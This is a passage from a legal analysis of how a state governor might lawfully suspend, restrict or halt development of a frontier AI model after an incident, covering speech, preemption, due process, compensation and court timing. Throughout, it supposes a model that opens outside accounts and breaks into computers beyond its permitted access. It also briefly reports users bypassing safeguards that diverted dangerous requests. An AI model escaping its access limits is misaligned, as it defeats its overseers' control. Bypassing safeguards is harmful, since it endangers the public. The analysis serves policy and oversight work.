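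Some dangers fit neither draft neatly. A model that explains how to make a pathogen, for example, threatens lives by giving information. The federal order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 raised a similar difficulty. According to Perez, the government acted because someone had found a way around safeguards that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling state interest, so a governor could meet that requirement of strict scrutiny. It would be harder to show that suspending the model is the least restrictive means, because Anthropic restored access after training a filter to block the bypass. A company facing a similar state order would propose a filter as the less restrictive alternative, and the governor would have to show why it would not work.

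### How the three orders would fare

The in-state access order affects only users in California, but it may be harder to defend under the First Amendment than under the Commerce Clause. Intermediate scrutiny requires the order to materially advance the state's interest. This order would cut off Californians' access to information while leaving most of the danger in place, unless local users were causing it.

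The worldwide service order silences far more speech, but it also fits the danger much better. With the draft about outside accounts, good evidence and no sign of retaliation, it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny for 14 days. The company's best chance of narrowing the order would be its proposal to keep the chat app running without access to outside computers, if it could prove that the restriction held. Judges would then find it hard to see why people should have to stop asking the app questions.

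The development order raises the weakest speech claims, because no member of the public loses access to anything. The company would argue that training a model is part of creating speech. It could cite *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects the process of tattooing as well as the finished tattoo, and struck down a city's ban on tattoo parlors. But a tattoo artist applies a chosen design, whereas much of training is a computer adjusting numbers that nobody reads. Engineers who use the model to write code or draft papers have a better claim, though they could use other tools for two weeks. The governor could weaken that claim by making clear that staff may still publish their research, discuss the model, and criticize the order.

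## Whether federal law or federal contracts override the order

President Trump's administration has opposed most state regulation of AI, so a governor who suspended a model could expect federal lawyers to side with the company. But those lawyers would have limited legal grounds, because federal policy overrides a state order only when a statute, a treaty or the Constitution gives it that force, and Congress has not passed a statute on the subject. The federal government's own use of the model could cause the governor more trouble than its opposition to state regulation.

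### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution puts valid federal statutes and treaties above state law. Express preemption applies when Congress bars states by statute from regulating a subject. Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room, even for rules that agree with its own. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and state rules, or when the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

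No federal statute expressly bars states from suspending AI models, and Congress has not created a regulatory scheme for AI like the one for nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court said the federal government had taken over the regulation of nuclear safety almost completely. It upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants only because the state's reasons were economic. A governor who suspended a model would be acting for safety reasons, so a comparable federal scheme for AI would probably defeat all three test orders through field preemption.

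The company's conflict preemption argument would be little stronger, since no federal law requires a developer to keep a model running. Courts also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power unless it made that purpose clear.

If no federal law overrides a governor's order, a president cannot override it with an executive order. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican prisoners on death row, and Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president's memorandum did not bind the state, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to turn that ruling into domestic law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officers.

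### The December 2025 order and its task force

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It commands federal agencies, not states, and directs:

- the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws;
- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and to make states that have them ineligible for some leftover broadband money;
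- other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants; and
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law displaces state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that much of this would work. Trump's order identified no federal statute that could displace the main state AI laws. The broadband money came to about $20 billion across all states, probably too little to influence California. The federal government can withhold grants only under criteria that Congress has set, which will seldom concern AI.

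The December order also probably does not cover a governor's emergency order. It targets "State AI laws", and a California governor would be using a general statute from 1970. But the task force may challenge any such law that is unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment", and federal officials could easily interpret that broadly enough to include a shutdown. They would still need a legal ground that a judge accepted.

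The administration has not yet won a ruling that federal policy overrides a state AI law. When it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the state's law violated the Equal Protection Clause, not that federal law preempted it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. By then, the Commerce Department had missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled.

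In August the Justice Department filed a statement in xAI's lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on AI tools for fake nude images. It argued that the state law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no side on whether the judge should block the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The judge refused to block the ban, but a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it in October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Because xAI's case rests on the First Amendment, the appeals court's decision does little to support the theory that federal policy overrides state law.

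The FTC's effort has gone no further. On July 1 it sought comment on a draft statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed its law, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Gibson Dunn had warned that a policy statement lacks the force of law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court likewise declined to defer to the FDA's announcement that its labeling rules displaced state lawsuits. The FTC's theory would not apply to a shutdown order anyway, because an order to stop serving a model does not require the developer to alter the model's truthful answers.

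A company might also point to the accord on AI that several developers signed with Trump in September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, so it can no more override state law than a private contract can. The accord could still matter as evidence if the company had kept its promises and could show a judge that outside auditors were already checking its safeguards.

The Justice Department created a second task force in November to coordinate its own enforcement on AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Despite the similar name, its job is not to sue states.

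### What Congress might do

Congress could override a governor's order in advance with one clear sentence in a statute. It had not done so by December 2026, and it was becoming less likely to. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the question will go to a House with a Democratic majority in January 2027, and that the sponsors of the leading bill there are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

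That bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 9(b) of the original version would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for transparency about risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. An order to switch off a model falls under none of these. The bill would also preserve generally applicable law, which should include California's Emergency Services Act.

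The company could still challenge parts of an order. A requirement to hire outside testers before restarting the model would look like an auditing obligation, and a demand for daily updates on the incident would look like a reporting obligation. The governor could avoid the first problem by having the state hire the testers. Trahan's November revision would remove the need for that precaution by making the federal rules a minimum and letting states give their residents stronger protection.

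A House draft from June 2026 posed a greater threat to governors' powers. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would clearly block the development order, although a governor could argue that the Emergency Services Act, under which the order would be issued, does not itself target AI development. The other two orders would be more likely to survive because they concern who may use a model.

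Congress could also give a federal agency the power to order shutdowns of AI systems, as a proposed bill would do for the Department of Homeland Security (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). That would not necessarily end the states' power, but a company would argue that Congress meant a federal official to decide.

### Federal orders to keep supplying the model

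The president could override a governor within a day under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president require companies to accept contracts the president considers necessary for national defense and perform them ahead of other work. A company that willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its executives risk a year in prison. Those penalties are small for a large developer, but they exceed California's. The Act also protects companies from damages and penalties that result from complying with a federal order.

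Suppose the president ordered the San Francisco company to keep supplying the model to a military command. The company could not obey both that order and a governor's worldwide service order, so the president's order would override the governor's, but only where the two conflict. The federal order would not require the company to keep the chat app open to the public or to serve a bank in Frankfurt. If the military contract also called for regular improvements to the model, it could override part of the development order too.

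Meatpacking provides a partial precedent. In April 2020, after COVID-19 outbreaks closed several large plants, Trump signed an executive order under the Act that gave the agriculture secretary authority to keep plants running. Workers in Texas later sued Tyson Foods over infections, and Tyson argued that it had been acting under federal direction. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a federal appeals court disagreed, because the government had encouraged the company to stay open but never ordered it to. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuits belonged in federal court, but the distinction between encouragement and an order would matter just as much to a governor. The governor's lawyers should therefore ask to see the order to the company rather than rely on a press release about it.

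The lawyers would also have to check that the power was in force, since Congress renews most of the Act for only a few years at a time. A president who used it would be responsible for keeping a suspect model running, which may deter its use more than any limit in the statute.

### When a federal agency uses the model

Even without an order under the Defense Production Act, the company could invoke intergovernmental immunity. This doctrine, which goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors.

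In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law for discriminating against the federal government. The law made it easier for people who fell ill after working at the Hanford nuclear site to win workers' compensation, but only if they had worked for federal contractors there. This imposed costs on the federal government that nobody else had to bear. None of the three test orders has this defect, because each treats federal customers like all the others.

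*GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) is the greater threat to the order. California had banned privately run detention centers, including those that held immigrants for the federal government, which relied on private contractors for nearly all its immigration detention in the state. The Ninth Circuit held, 8–3, that the ban was probably unconstitutional because it would let California override a federal decision about how to carry out federal work, even though the law was addressed to the contractors. The court accepted that states may apply many ordinary laws to federal contractors, including laws that raise their costs, but this ban went further by prohibiting the work itself.

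Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs uses the San Francisco company's model to summarize patients' records at its hospitals. The governor issues the worldwide service order, and the hospitals lose the model that afternoon.

The Justice Department would argue that a governor was deciding how federal doctors treat veterans. The governor would reply that California's detention law was permanent and applied to every private operator, while this order takes away one product for 14 days, during which the hospitals could use a rival's model or have staff read the records themselves. That reply is reasonable if a replacement is ready, but much weaker if federal security staff would need months to approve one, because the order would then stop the federal work altogether. In that case, a judge bound by *GEO Group* would probably protect the hospitals, most likely by lifting the order for federal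 users and leaving the rest in place.

A governor could avoid that dispute by exempting federal users from the start. The exemption would not count as discrimination, since it favors the federal government, and it would remove most of the possible conflict with the Defense Production Act. But it would reduce safety, more under some orders than others.

| Order | Effect on the federal hospitals | Safety cost of exempting them |
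|---|---|---|
| In-state access order | Hospitals in California lose the model | Small, because the model is still running for everyone outside the state |
| Worldwide service order | All of them lose it | Larger, because the company has to keep the model running, and it could open outside accounts again |
| Development order | None, unless the company is adapting the model for them | Potentially the largest, if engineers may go on training and using the model and call it federal work |

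The danger of leaving the model on also depends on how an agency runs it. If the Air Force had its own copy on a closed network, the model would have few ways to reach an outside server, and leaving it on would add little danger. The danger would be greater if an agency ran the model as an agent with internet access and passwords to other systems.

The company would cite the exemption for federal users to argue that a model safe enough for a veterans' hospital is safe enough for the hospital in Ohio. The best answer is that the Constitution may require the exemption, and that the state has not found federal use to be safe. The governor should state this in the order. The exemption should cover only agencies and the work contractors do for them, because otherwise every bank with a federal contract would claim it. The governor could also require the company to give federal users the same incident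 report that it gave Cal OES. The agencies might then switch the model off themselves, which would end the problem without a constitutional dispute.

Federal lawyers have already defended an AI company by arguing that the government needs it. The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines in Mississippi that power a data center. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data center critical to the economy and the military (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). In October the department filed another complaint, citing national security and the military's use of xAI's model Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The court had not ruled when that report appeared.

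A governor should expect similar filings within hours of a shutdown order, but the department's argument in Mississippi, that private groups cannot enforce federal law over the federal government's objection, would not work against a governor enforcing state law. The department also stressed that permits for the turbines were up to Mississippi, which had decided that none was needed. A governor could cite that deference to a state's judgment against the department.

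### Foreign affairs and national security

A president's policy has displaced state law without a statute only in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. The president had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims on those policies through a voluntary process, and California's threats of punishment undercut the agreements.

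The company could argue that the worldwide service order interferes with foreign policy in the same way, since cutting off a bank in Frankfurt does little to advance the national policy of "global AI dominance" declared in the December 2025 order. The argument is weak because that policy is not an agreement with a foreign government. *Garamendi* depended on such agreements, and in *Medellín* the Court treated the cases about settling foreign claims as a narrow group. The argument would become serious if the president had promised an ally access to this particular model, and the governor would then be wise to exempt that ally too.

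The in-state access order barely touches foreign affairs. Nor does the development order, unless it stops work that a foreign government is paying for.

National security does not by itself override state law either. The federal government needs a specific power, such as command of the armed forces or a statute authorizing its action. Federal and state restrictions can also coexist. In June, the Commerce Department closed two Anthropic models to foreign nationals. If a governor had ordered the company to withdraw those models from everyone, it could have obeyed both orders by following the stricter one. The case would be harder if federal officials later cleared the models for release and the governor still wanted them withdrawn. Clearance usually means only that federal law no longer forbids something, but a court might find that Congress wanted the federal decision to be final.

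### One national decision-maker or several

The administration's first argument for deciding such matters nationally is that fifty "discordant" sets of state rules are a burden, which is a weak objection to one short order from a company's home state. A better argument is about risk. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI quotes policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who worry that one state's view of the right trade-off "may not be representative of the country as a whole". California's voters could end up deciding how much danger people in Ohio must accept, or how much usefulness they must give up. Federal officials may also have intelligence about a model that no governor can see, and they can give orders to data centers in Texas and Tennessee.

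The same commentary replies that preferring national rules is usually sound, but that excluding the states from AI safety was a mistake as things stood in June 2025. Little has changed in Congress since. Levy, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reports that Congress has stalled while states have kept legislating despite the president's warning, including on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Many state officials would welcome a national law. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for one in September, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois wrote the same month, in *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (2026), that elected leaders cannot look away when the people building AI say that time is running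 out.

In *The Myth of Inevitability* (November 2026), the law professor David Rubenstein goes further, arguing that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their residents. A moral duty does not create legal authority, so this argument would not help a New York governor whose statute does not grant the power to command a company. But like preemption, the argument depends on whether Congress has acted. If Congress created a federal official with the power and staff to stop a dangerous model, the states' claim would be much weaker, both morally and legally.

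The xAI case suggests another reason not to rely on a single decision-maker. The federal government is a large customer of AI companies and regards their success as a national goal, so it may be slow to shut down a model that its own agencies use. A governor has different conflicts of interest, because these companies provide so much tax revenue and employment. The objection that a governor lacks the national view is stronger against a long shutdown than in the first days, when no federal official may yet have looked at the evidence. A governor could meet much of this objection by having the order lapse as soon as a federal agency with authority over the model takes charge of the investigation.

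## Hearings, compensation and the court challenge

A governor who suspends a model within hours of an incident does so without first giving the company a hearing. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing beforehand. But for more than a century the US Supreme Court has let officials act first in an emergency, as long as the owner can get a hearing afterwards.

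### Acting first and holding the hearing later

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying that it had gone bad and that they meant to destroy it. The company refused, and the city stopped all goods from entering or leaving the building. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in storage, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), reasoning that the city would have to guard the food until the hearing and that a guard might not be enough.

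A governor could say the same about the San Francisco company's model. The company might promise to contain the model until a hearing, but state officials could not easily check that it was doing so, and its engineers have already failed once to cut off the model's access.

The poultry case also supports the company on two points. The inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, who could sue afterwards and make them prove to a jury that the food was unfit. The U.S. Supreme Court also said that closing the whole warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", so a governor should suspend only the suspect model.

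The right to sue afterwards is less useful now than it was in 1908. Section 8655 of California's Government Code protects the state from claims over discretionary decisions under the Emergency Services Act, and Bromberg notes in SCOCAblog that several appellate cases on the Act have concerned this kind of immunity. A quick hearing therefore matters more to a company that is unlikely to win damages.

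Officials can act before a hearing without conclusive evidence. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the seizure of Nutrilite, a food supplement that nobody thought was dangerous. Officials believed that its sales booklet misled buyers, and the government seized shipments eleven times in four months. The Court accepted that such seizures can do a business irreparable damage, but held that officials needed only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for their belief, and did not have to hear the company first. Justice Jackson dissented because the trial court had found that the government brought so many cases in order to harass the company.

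The governor could rely on *Ewing* only in part. Each seizure of Nutrilite began a court case in which the company would get a full hearing, but a governor's order starts no case unless somebody sues. The Court also said that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned", and the AI developer would answer that the order against it also concerns speech.

Mine closures are the closest match. A federal law of 1977 requires the interior secretary to halt coal mining at once if an inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger, meaning that it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. Congress was thinking of the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam made of coal waste collapsed in West Virginia, killing more than 120 people. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981),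 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the secretary could order these closures without first holding a hearing. A mine operator can ask for temporary relief, and the secretary must answer within five days. The closure expires after 30 days unless officials hold a hearing at or near the mine.

The trial judge in *Hodel* found the standard too subjective, partly because one company had got three closures overturned on appeal. The Supreme Court thought those reversals showed that the review process was working. It left open the possibility of a different result if an agency showed a pattern of abuse.

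### What a suspension order would need

California's Emergency Services Act has no procedure equivalent to the mining law's. In the California Court of Appeal case *640 Tenth, LP v. Newsom* (2022), San Diego restaurants and gyms argued that the governor had to follow the state's rules for making regulations, which normally require 45 days for public comment. The court disagreed because the Act says emergency orders take effect immediately. It added that the Act does not require a governor to support a proclamation with substantial evidence or a list of studies.

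That ruling concerned state law, so a federal judge could still ask whether the company had received due process. *Tentative Ruling* (Crandall, 2022) describes a pandemic case in which nail salon owners in Orange County complained that they had received no hearing. A federal court answered that the orders covered large areas and did not single out a few people. That reasoning does not exempt an order naming one company from the need for a hearing, so the pandemic cases help a governor less here than they seem to. It would help to write the order as a rule for any model that behaves the same way, but a judge who saw that only one model fitted the rule would probably still expect a hearing.

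The governor's lawyers could write the missing procedure into the order itself:

- **Evidence.** Technical advisers sign a statement of what the logs show, what they infer from it and what they could not check.
- **Standard.** The order applies because the model can reasonably be expected to break into computers again, and to cause serious harm in California, before the company can prevent it.
- **Review.** The company may reply at once, and an official who did not help write the order answers in writing within two days. The five days allowed in *Hodel* would use up more than a third of a 14-day order.
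- **Scope and expiry.** The order covers one model, permits supervised tests of the fix and lapses after 14 days.

The lack of a prior hearing would probably not defeat any of the three test orders if it included these terms. Otherwise, the governor would have to argue that the company's own lawsuit was a sufficient hearing. *Ewing* gives some support to that argument, but the argument would depend heavily on how quickly a court could act.

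### When the state has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Fourteenth applies the rule to states. California's emergency statute separately requires the state to pay the "reasonable value" of anything the governor commandeers. A company that lost two weeks of revenue would claim under both the Constitution and the statute.

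The commandeering claim is the simpler of the two. In *640 Tenth*, the court followed decisions from Minnesota and New Jersey and held that commandeering means taking over property, so a governor who orders owners to close their businesses has not commandeered anything. But this part of the opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other judges. Three months later, Crandall tentatively let the nail salons' claim for payment go ahead because neither side had cited a published California decision on the point. The reading in *640 Tenth* is still the more natural one. All three test orders require the company to stop using its own property, so the state should owe nothing under section 8572.

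Under the Constitution, a state must always compensate the owner if it permanently occupies property or destroys all its economic value. For lesser restrictions, judges use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action.

The time limit makes it very hard for the company to show a large enough loss. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build anything for 32 months while planners studied how to protect the lake. They argued that the agency had taken the whole value of their land for that period. The Supreme Court refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property, because land keeps much of its value if the owner may use it again later. But the Court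 said that courts might be especially skeptical of a moratorium lasting more than a year.

The California Court of Appeal cited one federal court's view that a property must usually lose well over 85 percent of its value for a court to find a taking, and a Ninth Circuit decision that a loss of up to 92.5 percent was not a taking. Lost income may not count at all. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order dismissing COVID moratoria challenges* (2025) cites an earlier ruling that landlords barred from evicting tenants had to show a severe fall in the value of their property. County officials argue in *County Defendants Answering Brief* (2026) that operating losses cannot show a taking.

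The company could reply, correctly, that a model, unlike land, loses its value quickly as rivals release better ones, but this would not help its case much. If a model has a commercial life of six months, a 14-day order uses up about 8 percent of it.

The company would have a stronger argument about its expectations. In *640 Tenth*, this factor somewhat favored the restaurants and gyms because hardly anyone foresaw the closures at the start of 2020. A frontier developer in 2026, however, has had more warning, after a year of public argument over kill switches.

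The reason for the order counts heavily against compensation. Courts have denied it to the owners of a gold mine that the government closed in wartime and a New Jersey flea market that officials closed for five months because the army had left live munitions on the site. The San Francisco company has a weaker claim than those owners because they had not created the problem, while the company built the model that is opening the accounts.

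The fairness argument for compensation is that one company should not bear a cost for everyone's benefit. Siddell (2026) makes that argument for San Diego landlords in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, after a California appeals court held in December 2025 that an emergency exception defeated their claim over an eviction ban. Siddell objects that an emergency does not let a government put public burdens on a small class of owners. An order against a single developer would put the burden on the smallest possible class. The argument would be most appealing if the outside experts found that the company's fix had worked all along and it had lost two weeks of business needlessly. Even then, current law would probably not entitle it to compensation.

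In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organizers onto farms. The Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections, so the order's requirement to admit outside testers should state that their purpose is to carry out such inspections.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the San Francisco company has $36.5 billion a year in revenue, all from the suspended model. That is $100 million a day, so a 14-day worldwide service order would cost it $1.4 billion, or 3.8 percent of the year's revenue. It would lose less than that in profit, because a model that serves nobody needs much less computing.

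| Legal theory | Who bears the company's loss | How a court would measure payment |
|---|---|---|
| The order is a lawful closure | The company and its investors | No payment |
| The state has commandeered the model | California taxpayers | Reasonable value of what the state took over, which may differ from lost revenue |
| The closure is a taking | California taxpayers | Market value of the property taken |
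| The order was unlawful but not a taking | Mostly the company, because of official immunity | Damages, if any official is liable |

If taxpayers had to cover the full $1.4 billion, it would come to about $36 for each of California's 39 million residents. The state could afford that once, but a governor would hesitate to risk it, particularly before a third or fourth renewal.

None of these theories helps customers much. A hospital in Ohio that paid staff overtime to replace the model could rarely recover the money from California, since the state took nothing from the hospital. Its contract with the company might entitle it to a refund, although many contracts excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from performing.

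The other two orders would cost less at first. If a tenth of the company's revenue came from California, the in-state access order would cost it $140 million over 14 days. The development order would not reduce revenue immediately, but the company would keep paying for idle computers and engineers, and a two-week delay could matter a great deal if a rival was about to release something better.

### Choosing a court

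The company would sue the governor and the officials who would enforce the order, such as the attorney general and the director of Cal OES. It could not sue California itself in federal court, because states have immunity there. But *Ex parte Young* (1908) allows a federal judge to order state officials to stop violating federal law.

The same immunity would split the company's case between state and federal court. Under *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), a federal judge may not order state officials to obey state law. The company's best argument under the Emergency Services Act, that the governor's power is limited to "the area designated", therefore belongs in state court. Its Commerce Clause argument would have a better chance in federal court, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions are binding.

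The nail salons sued in federal court in February 2021. In July the judge dismissed their state-law claims because of immunity and rejected their federal claims on the merits. When they sued again in state court, Crandall concluded that they could not reargue the federal due process claim they had lost. A company with 14 days has no time to try one court and then the other. It would have to file two lawsuits at once or bring every claim in state court, where judges can also decide federal questions.

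The timing of the company's federal suit would also matter. If the governor's lawyers had already asked the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the order, a federal judge might decline to hear the company's case. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971) and later decisions, federal courts generally decline to interfere with certain enforcement cases that a state has already begun.

### The first hearing

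The company would ask for a temporary restraining order, which preserves the existing situation for a few days until a judge can hear more evidence. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court set out what a party must show to get a preliminary injunction, and federal judges use the same test for restraining orders:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the court's help;
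3. the balance of hardships favors it; and
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit uses a more flexible test. A party that raises serious questions on the merits can get an injunction without showing that it is likely to win, if the hardships tip sharply in its favor. California's state judges mainly weigh the chance of success against the harm to each side.

Courts usually do not treat lost money as irreparable harm, because they can award damages later. But the company probably could not recover its losses from the state, and federal courts often treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable. A stronger state defense against paying damages therefore makes it easier for the company to show that it needs an injunction. The governor would do better to concede irreparable harm and argue about the danger.

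A federal judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, and that order can last 14 days, the same length as the governor's suspension order. If issued on the first day, it could block the suspension for all 14 days, unless the legislature adopts the state's proposal to keep shutdown orders in force during review. In state court, a judge who grants a restraining order without notice normally has to hold the next hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause, so the hearing could take place after the suspension had expired.

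### How fast courts ruled in the pandemic

Trial judges ruled fastest, in one case within a day, while the higher courts took much longer.

On October 6, 2020, Governor Cuomo of New York limited attendance at worship services, according to *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo* (2020) by Gibson Dunn, which represented the diocese. A federal judge refused a restraining order on October 9. The Supreme Court blocked the limits on November 25, fifty days after Cuomo issued them.

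| Case | Trial judge's first ruling | Ruling by a higher court |
|---|---|---|
| *Gallagher* (June 2020 election order) | Suspended the order one day after the lawsuit | Reversed the suspension in July 2020 |
| *Diocese* (worship limits of October 6, 2020) | Refused a restraining order on October 9 | Supreme Court blocked the limits on November 25 |
| *Tandon* (lawsuit filed in October 2020) | Refused an injunction on February 5, 2021 | Supreme Court blocked the limits on April 9, 2021 |
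| *640 Tenth* (closures from August 2020) | Refused an injunction on March 3, 2021 | Upheld the dismissal on May 13, 2022 |

A 14-day order would have expired before any of these higher courts ruled. In *Tandon v. Newsom*, the last step alone took ten days, from the Ninth Circuit's denial of relief on March 30 to the Supreme Court's decision. Appeals courts can move faster when they only have to put a ruling on hold, as the California Court of Appeal did within days at a later stage of *Gallagher*. The company or the governor might get such a stay within two weeks, but probably not a reasoned decision on whether the order was lawful.

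Some of the slower cases ended without a useful answer. The California Court of Appeal recounted in *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom* that the state withdrew its color-coded restrictions in June 2021, while Ghost Golf was appealing the denial of an injunction. The court therefore dismissed that appeal as moot. A federal judge dismissed another challenge four years after a Nevada City restaurant and others began it in 2020, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge dismisses COVID-era case against California restrictions* (2024).

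The lawsuit would not necessarily end when the AI order expired. Courts may still decide a dispute that ends too quickly for ordinary review and is likely to happen again, and a claim for money survives the order's expiry. A ruling a year later could affect how the next emergency is handled, but it would not restore the two weeks the company lost or undo anything the model had done after a judge wrongly let it run.

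The company could disobey the order while it waited, but it would risk more than the Emergency Services Act's $1,000 fine. A county fined a San Jose church $1,228,700 for refusing for seven months to follow the county's rules on face coverings, and the state's highest court let the fine stand, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court leaves standing million-dollar pandemic health violation fine against church* (2025). The church, Calvary Chapel San Jose, argued in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that the fine was excessive. The county had relied on its own power to impose fines, and no comparable fine exists for defying a governor's AI order. But once a judge has ordered the company to comply, its officers risk jail for contempt.

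### How much judges defer

A governor's lawyers usually start with *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 case about smallpox vaccination. Henning Jacobson wanted to prove that vaccination was ineffective and dangerous. The Supreme Court knew that some doctors agreed with him, but held that the legislature could choose between competing medical theories and that a jury should not revisit that choice. A governor would argue that the same rule applies to competing theories about software.

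Early in the pandemic, most judges read *Jacobson* as giving states broad emergency powers. In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused to block California's limits on worship, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials should have especially broad latitude where the science is uncertain. The Court also refused to intervene in a Nevada case that July. It changed direction after Justice Barrett joined, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* describes.

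Cuomo's order allowed ten people at a religious service in the areas with the most infections and 25 in the next tier, whatever the size of the building. Nearby businesses the state considered essential could admit any number of people. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), five U.S. Supreme Court justices applied strict scrutiny and found the limits much tighter than necessary. They accepted that judges are not public health experts, but said the Constitution still applies in a pandemic. Justice Gorsuch added that *Jacobson* had never been a reason to relax the protection of religion.

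*Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) went further, holding by five votes to four that a state must meet strict scrutiny whenever it treats any comparable secular activity better than worship. Activities are comparable if they pose similar risks. California had limited gatherings in homes to three households, which prevented some residents from holding Bible studies. The state had to explain why the precautions it accepted in shops and hair salons would not be enough for prayer at home.

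These decisions strengthened judicial review of restrictions on religious worship but did much less for ordinary businesses. More than a year after *Tandon*, the restaurants and gyms in *640 Tenth* lost their case. The trial judge had observed that every court to consider such businesses' equal protection claims had upheld the restrictions. A developer arguing only about lost revenue should expect the same deference. To get stricter review, it would have to persuade the judge that the order restricts speech.

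The reasoning in *Tandon* could still help the company. Suppose a rival's model had also opened outside accounts, and the governor had let the rival install a monitor and carry on. The San Francisco company would ask why a monitor was not enough for its own model, and even under the most lenient standard, the governor would need some rational answer. But the models would have to pose comparable risks, so pointing to rivals whose models had shown no such behavior would not help the company.

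Courts would also have a reason to defer less than in *Jacobson*, where a legislature had specifically authorized compulsory vaccination and a local board of health had decided that the outbreak required it. An AI order would come from one governor acting under a general statute, with advisers who might have known about the problem for only a day or two.

### Weighing disputed evidence about a model

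In the imagined case, the parties accept what the company reported to Cal OES but disagree about whether its fix worked. The company is asking for the restraining order, so it has the burden of proof. It also has nearly all the evidence.

The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models gives an idea of the arguments. According to Perez, the federal government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process "grounded in technical facts".

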